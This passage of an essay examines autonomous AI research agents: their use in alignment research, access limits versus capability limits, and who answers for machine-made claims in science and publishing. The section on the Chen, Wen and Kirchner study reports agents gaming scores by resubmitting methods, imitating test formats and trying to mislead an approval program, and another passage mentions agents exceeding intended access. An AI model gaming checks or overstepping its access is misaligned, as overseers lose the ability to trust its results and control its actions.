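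Opponents of a ban usually reply that restrictions also harm people. *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research* recommends that laboratories and journals consider which research tasks nobody should automate, and accepts that such limits would make research less productive. The lost productivity is especially hard to accept when the research is meant to protect people. A rule against autonomous work on viruses might delay a vaccine as well as a weapon, and a ban on AI systems that study AI would stop them from looking for ways to make AI safer.

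### Machines that work on AI safety

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how well AI agents can do this protective work. Two of the three researchers are affiliated with Anthropic, whose Claude Opus 4.8 powered the agents. The study covered ten known faults of language models, including deception, agreeing with a user's false belief, and making claims that a source doesn't support. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes, saw the scores and tried again.

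The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method closed. A model that improved from 60% to 80% on a test would have closed half the gap. Each fault had three to five tests, and the agents had to raise the geometric mean of their results, which penalises neglecting any one test. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and 1% on a third would score about 19%, while the ordinary average would be 54%.

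The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on a further test the agents never saw. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Experienced safety researchers, 28 in total, proposed methods for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

The comparison with people favored the agents. The human researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' best method was chosen from roughly 150 attempts. With that many attempts, the best result was probably due in part to luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and add that researchers at leading companies might have done better.

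In another test, closer to AI improving its successor, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the score covers only those ten faults.

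An AI monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, agents imitated the format of a test or tried to mislead the program that approved proposals. None of the 39 is among the methods that the study reports. But the monitor used the same model as the agents and may have missed some cheating. Chen and colleagues say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a system more intent on high scores might tamper with the tests.

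The study is good evidence that autonomy helps when people already know what the fault is and can measure it. It doesn't show that agents can find a fault nobody has thought of, or that the improvements last through extensive further training. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much safety research involves vague tasks that people find hard to supervise, so even agents that aren't trying to deceive anyone could make systematic errors that neither they nor people notice. A company might then wrongly conclude that its next model was safe.

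Having people approve all 1,601 methods would have taken about 50 working days, at 15 minutes per method. It would take them much less time to choose the tests, examine the ten winning methods and look for faults that the tests missed. These are also the tasks where the agents have the least to guide them.

### Limiting access or limiting ability

A developer who wants to make a research system safer can restrict what it may do and see, or can make it less capable. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, prefers the first approach. He scores a system from 0 to 1 on intelligence (I), relevant knowledge (K) and control (C), which is the set of actions it can actually take. He represents its effect on the world as:

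IKC + KC + C

Every term in the formula includes control (C), so a system with no control has no effect, however intelligent it is. If intelligence (I) is 0.5, K is 0.8 and C is 0.1, the total is 0.22. Doubling intelligence raises the total only to 0.26, while doubling control raises it to 0.44. Luuk offers the formula as a simple sketch, and nobody has measured these quantities in real systems.

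He supports it with a simulation of agents that test hypotheses. An agent picks the best available hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks one at random. If a share r of the hypotheses are productive, its chance of picking a productive one is:

β + (1 − β)r

When 5% of hypotheses are productive, an agent with a β of 0.9 succeeds about 90% of the time and one with a β of 0.1 succeeds about 15% of the time, so the better agent is roughly six times as fast. When half are productive, it is less than twice as fast. It can never be more than nine times as fast (0.9/0.1).

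Approval requirements reduce a better agent's advantage further. In the simulation of purely digital research, the better agent finished 8.6 times as fast as the weaker one, but only 2.8 times as fast when ten steps needed slow authorisation, because the wait added the same amount of time for both. Slow experiments also limit what intelligence can achieve. When each test took 100 times as long, even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed about 96 times as long to finish.

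Some of this follows from how Luuk defines intelligence. In his model, greater intelligence only helps an agent choose better hypotheses. It doesn't help the agent invent a faster test, work out the answer without testing, or persuade someone to skip the approval. He counts breaking into a computer as gaining control rather than using intelligence. That is a reasonable definition, but in practice a more capable system is likely to be better at breaking in. The agents in the Hugging Face attack went beyond the access people had meant to give them.

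Luuk accepts that his protections are weaker in purely digital fields, where tests are fast, and recommends making some steps depend on the physical world. This suits drug research, which already depends on slow experiments. It is harder to apply to AI research, where a company would have to slow its own work on purpose.

Restricting access has a big advantage over restricting ability, because it leaves a capable system free to do useful work. Chen and colleagues gave a strong model a fixed amount of computing time for each method and used the operating system to keep the hidden test data out of its reach. A weaker model would probably have found worse methods. (Bengio's proposed Scientist AI would keep the ability too, but remove the goals.)

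A company that lets agents write and run code on its own network needs good evidence that the agents can't get past their access limits. Until it has that evidence, a less capable system would be safer.

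## Who answers for a claim that no person worked out

Some AI research systems will publish false claims, or fail to credit the people whose ideas they used, whatever limits companies put on them. Suppose a system reports that compound X slows disease Y, a hospital gives X to its patients, and X does nothing. No person chose the compound or drew the conclusion, but the patients will still want somebody to answer for the false claim.

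### Four duties

Answering for a claim involves four duties:

- **Explaining it:** giving the grounds for the claim and replying to questions.
- **Correcting it:** changing or withdrawing the claim, and telling those who relied on it.
- **Bearing the consequences:** losing money, reputation or a job if the claim was careless.
- **Crediting its sources:** naming the people whose ideas and data the claim depends on.

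| Duty | Machine | User | Developer | Journal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain | Can supply records and reasons, though the reasons may not match how it reached the result | Can explain the parts they followed | Can explain how it built the model, but seldom this result | Can demand an explanation |
| Correct | Can draft a correction | Can request a retraction and warn the hospital | Can repair the model and warn its other users | Can publish a correction or retraction |
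| Bear the consequences | Cannot | Reputation, job, sometimes a lawsuit | Money and reputation | Mostly reputation |
| Credit sources | Can search for earlier work, but may miss or omit it | Can check the citations | Can check what the model learned from | Can refuse a paper with poor citations |

The machine can help with three of these duties, but it has no money to compensate a patient, and there is little reason to think it minds a bad reputation. The biologist who used it, the journal and the developer depend on each other. The biologist can ask for a retraction, but only the journal can issue one, and only the developer can find out whether the same fault has misled other biologists.

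### Why journals do not accept machines as authors

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors tells journals not to list chatbots as authors, because chatbots cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. The committee's *Use of AI by Authors* also requires people to disclose how they used AI, and hiding it may count as misconduct. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) adds that an AI tool cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright, because it is not a legal entity. The American Mathematical Society has adopted the same statement in its *Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

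Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, defend this rule for systems that do most of a project by themselves. The paper appeared online in September. Their argument is roughly:

1. An author must be able to take moral responsibility for the work.
2. Only someone who understands moral duties, and has an inner motivation to act on them, can do that.
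3. There isn't enough evidence that current AI systems have such understanding or motivation.
4. Therefore, journals should not list them as authors.

They compare a machine to a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a shop. The child caused the damage, but a parent who should have been watching may be to blame. They accept that some philosophers reject the third step and that future systems might qualify.

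COPE's reason would apply even to a machine that understood its duties perfectly, because the machine still couldn't pay damages. Governments could give machines legal status, as they have done for companies, but Resnik and colleagues expect AI companies to have an interest in shifting liability onto their products.

Resnik and colleagues give researchers three duties. Researchers should oversee the AI system throughout, as they would a graduate student who will make some mistakes. They should disclose its name and version and what it did. After publication, they should answer questions, correct errors and respond to accusations of misconduct, even if the system fabricated the data. US rules allow a finding of misconduct for recklessness, and Resnik and colleagues consider it reckless to use AI for research without reviewing its output. But they admit that such a charge would be unprecedented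 and would first require distinguishing recklessness from ordinary negligence.

If a machine does nearly all the work, a paper may have no eligible author. Resnik and colleagues would require people to contribute more, preferably from the start, or at least by auditing the data or repeating an experiment. An audit is worth having anyway, but it would be wasteful to give a person unnecessary work just so the paper has an author.

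Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, objects that many human authors don't meet the standard either. ICMJE requires each author to accept accountability for all aspects of the work, yet in large medical studies a data analyst may barely understand the hypothesis, and often nobody can vouch for the whole paper. (Hardwig's 99 physicists were in much the same position.) Levy describes three options:

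- Journals could drop accountability as a requirement, in which case some AI systems already qualify as authors.
- They could enforce it strictly, which would exclude AI systems and many people, and leave some papers with no author at all.
- They could hold each author accountable only for their own contribution. This would exclude AI systems but few of the people who now count as authors.

The last option describes human collaboration best. But if a machine did the analysis alone, nobody is accountable for it unless a person who didn't do it takes responsibility. Pennock's *AI and Responsible Authorship* defines authorship in a way that allows this. He thinks an author's main job is to authorise a paper as a fair representation of the evidence, more than to write it. A biologist could authorise a machine's analysis after examining it, but not one she had no way to examine.

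### Separating credit from responsibility

OpenAI objected to naming people as authors of the ten mathematical results it released in August. It argued that if people signed a proof that a machine had produced alone, they would give a false picture of what the machine did and of their own intellectual work, but it took responsibility for the proofs' correctness. By contrast, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* says that both credit and responsibility belong to people within the mathematical community, and that mathematicians should give neither to a machine.

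The two sides agree that a machine can't be responsible, but they disagree about credit. Credit rewards people, for example by helping a mathematician get a job, and it records where an idea came from. A machine doesn't need the reward, but readers still need to know where the idea came from. If a mathematician signed a machine's proof as her own, a university might hire her for an ability she doesn't have.

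People already separate credit from responsibility in other work. A newspaper's editor answers for an article that carries a reporter's name. In the United States, a company can own a patent, but only a person can be its inventor. A paper on compound X could likewise name the system that found the compound, the people who answer for the paper and the scientists whose work the system used.

Much of the Leiden Declaration is compatible with this. It asks mathematicians to disclose their tools, try to find the sources behind a result, and say openly when they can't attribute an idea properly. Its refusal to credit machines makes most sense when a company is announcing the result, because praise for a model also advertises it, and the mathematicians whose papers it learned from may get no share of the praise or the income.

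OpenAI's promise is also narrower than it sounds. A proof can be entirely correct and still present another person's idea as new.

### The misconduct charge

Mathematicians made this complaint about two of the ten results. One improves the best estimate of how tightly balls can fit together in spaces with very many dimensions. Its proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper by Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator, but OpenAI presented the argument as its own in the manuscript, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. Miller says the company effectively plagiarised him. He calls the practice deliberate and systematic, and thinks it points to research misconduct.

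The other result, in group theory, combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. OpenAI had announced that no one had made progress on the main result for its problems in at least ten years, a claim it later changed. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge believes that OpenAI's mathematicians did their best to credit the ideas correctly in the paper, and he blames the company's publicity for the exaggeration. OpenAI replied that it was meeting the standards people generally expect of human mathematicians and would make small updates.

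Miller has a good case that OpenAI failed to credit him, but the public evidence that it did so deliberately is much weaker. A model may repeat an argument from its training text or arrive at it independently, and the proof could look the same either way. The Harvard mathematician Melanie Wood noticed similar omissions in OpenAI's Erdős proof in May. She says in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that it would be "professional malpractice" if a person had known the earlier results and not credited them. That test is hard to apply to a model because it's unclear what would count as the model knowing a paper.

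OpenAI's duty to give credit doesn't depend on the answer. A mathematician who rediscovers an old argument should cite the earlier paper as soon as she learns of it, even though she did nothing wrong. Whether OpenAI deserves blame depends on how carefully it looked for earlier work before publishing. It put the computing cost of finding all ten solutions at about $2,000, so it could surely have paid specialists to search the literature. For its October release, it published procedures for revising and citing the manuscripts, according to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*. That is an improvement, but other mathematicians still have to find any missing citations.

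### Who found the enzymes?

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unusual system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system has an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, with an array of repeated sequences beside the enzyme's gene. Nobody yet knows what it does. Anthropic's scientists had asked for interesting new examples of this kind of enzyme. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 AI agents searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them down to 20. One agent noticed the repeats and reported them, and people then analysed and tested the finding.

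Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen says his group had been studying the same system for four years but had not published its work. He had given Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a paper about the system. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that journalists reviewed his messages and other records, which seemed to show that Claude was extensively involved in his research. His group had also analysed data from the 2022 experiment that Anthropic's agents later used.

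Anthropic says it knew of no published work describing the system, that it did not train Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists can't read those conversations. It acknowledges that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme, as NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes, and claims only to have discovered the pattern beside it. Mestre says his group had found the pattern more than a year earlier.

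Mestre may have found the system first, and Claude may still have found it again without his drafts. Mestre told CNN that he can't show that Anthropic took his work. He thinks it more likely that the search relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

The evidence is mixed on how independently the agents worked. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin says that Anthropic's scientists gave the agents five examples of the enzymes to start from, and that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. But Gustavo Sudre of King's College London says it is a real change that the agents used their own judgement about what was interesting.

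Mestre's records could show that his group was first, but they can't show whether his work reached Claude, because Anthropic controls the training data. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that two mathematicians similarly allege that OpenAI had access to their data and used their ideas to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which OpenAI denies. For now, TNW observes, whether a researcher can safely use a company's AI on unpublished work "depends on believing the lab".

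An independent auditor could search Claude's training data for passages from Mestre's drafts and read the agents' logs, without publishing anyone's private conversations. If the auditor found nothing, that would be good evidence for Anthropic but not proof, since the information might have been reworded. Meanwhile, Anthropic could acknowledge his group's earlier work without admitting to having used it. Mestre is moving his projects to other companies' models.

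### Signing without control

Scientists post papers on arXiv before peer review, and every author who signs a paper takes full responsibility for its content, however it was produced. In May 2026 the site announced a one-year ban for authors who leave "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check AI-generated material. Examples of such evidence include citations of papers that don't exist and a chatbot's leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers (CERN Courier, 2026). After the ban, authors can post only papers that a peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted (ETV Bharat, 2026). A moderator must flag the problem, a section chair must confirm it, and authors can appeal. Research-integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

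Conferences have different rules on the use of AI. ICLR, one of the largest in machine learning, required authors at its 2026 meeting to disclose their use of language models and held the authors responsible for the result. Agents4Science, an experimental conference in October 2025, required each paper to list an AI system as first author.

A ban works best against errors that authors can find cheaply. Suppose an unchecked paper has a 10% chance of containing an invented reference, moderators would notice one in five of these, and a ban would cost the author 500 hours of work. The expected penalty is:

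0.1 × 0.2 × 500 = 10 hours

That is a good reason to spend three hours checking the references, but not 300 hours checking a long proof, where moderators would rarely have incontrovertible evidence of carelessness anyway.

Since 1 October arXiv has also limited how many papers each person may submit. It received 40,363 submissions in September, almost twice as many as two years earlier. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) describes the limit as a stopgap while the site improves its moderation. If signing a paper means having checked it, there is a limit to how many papers one person can sign. At ten hours per paper, someone who worked 2,000 hours a year could check 200 papers and do no other work.

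The hardest case is a result that the person signing for it couldn't check, however long they had. If a hospital's research director had to sign every claim from a machine whose reasoning no one can follow, she could lose her job over an error she had no way of finding. The hospital would keep the machine, and its next claim would be no more reliable. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

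One answer is that she could have refused to sign. That answer is fair to a professor who chooses to publish 50 papers he hasn't read. It is much less fair to a junior researcher whose employer expects a signature, and it doesn't help if every qualified person would have to refuse.

A better answer is to let people take responsibility for only part of the work. For compound X, one biologist could vouch for the measurements and a statistician for the analysis, and the hospital could answer for its decision to treat patients. If nobody could vouch for the explanation that X blocks a certain protein, the paper would have to present it as an untested suggestion. This extends Levy's third option to people who checked part of the work without producing it. It also fits the publisher's guidance in *Be transparent*, which asks researchers to document which decisions were theirs and which outputs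 came from AI.

### Institutions, records and insurance

The organisation that uses a machine usually has more control than the person who signs. It can pay for replications, buy a better system or stop publishing, so making it liable puts the cost on a party that can reduce the risk. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* warns of a "responsibility gap", in which no person is clearly responsible for harm, and suggests that institutions may need specialists in validating AI. Such a specialist would need the power to stop a publication, because otherwise the organisation could blame them for errors they couldn't prevent.

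Liability also has to be divided between users and developers. It seems reasonable for the developer to pay if a hidden fault in its model misled every hospital, and for a hospital to pay if it used the model on patients outside the group the developer had tested it on. Without good records, each could blame the other.

The journal norms in *AI and authorship* already require authors to report the tool, its version where available, its provider, when they used it and for what. ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují* reports that an advisory group of mathematicians would go further and have AI companies publish all the prompts they give their agents, along with the agents' reasoning. Resnik and colleagues suggest giving each research system a permanent identifier, so that scientists could notice if papers produced with it shared an error. They point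 out that models keep changing, so it may be hard to decide whether an updated system is still the same one.

Records help people explain a claim and credit its sources, but it would take something like insurance to compensate anyone the claim harms. Suppose a hospital's machine makes 10,000 treatment recommendations a year, and one in 1,000 causes $200,000 of harm. The expected cost is $2 million a year, or $200 per recommendation. If an audit would halve the error rate, the hospital should be willing to pay up to $100 per recommendation for it. An insurer that lowered its price after an audit would give the hospital a reason to arrange one.

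This depends on errors being independent. Suppose instead that the machine is usually flawless, but each year there is a 1% chance that one faulty formula harms 1,000 patients. The expected cost is still $2 million, but the insurer might collect premiums for decades and then owe $200 million at once. With a new kind of system, the insurer would also have to guess whether the chance was 1% or 10%.

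Insurance covers only losses for which someone is legally liable, and a mathematician who wastes a year on a false theorem usually has no claim against anybody. A payment also wouldn't settle Miller's complaint, because he wants credit for his argument.

### Labels and editorial responsibility

In the European Union, accepting responsibility for a text can remove the duty to disclose that AI wrote it. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires organisations to disclose when text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest is AI-generated. This duty does not apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Some law-enforcement uses are also exempt. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the duty. Fines can reach €15 million or, for a company, 3% of its worldwide annual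 turnover if that is more.

A European health website that publishes an AI-written article about compound X must label it as AI-generated, unless an editor has reviewed the article and the site takes editorial responsibility for it. Medical journals that follow the ICMJE recommendations are stricter, because their authors must both take responsibility and disclose their use of AI.

The European exception makes sense if the label is meant to warn readers that nobody has checked the text. It is less helpful to readers who want to know where a claim came from, for example to avoid treating two articles by the same model as independent evidence. It may also encourage people to take responsibility for text they haven't properly checked, since Article 50 doesn't specify how thorough the review must be. An editor with no medical training might read the article on compound X for two minutes, and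 the site could then try to claim the exception. A careful publisher could name both the model and the editor, and state what the editor checked.
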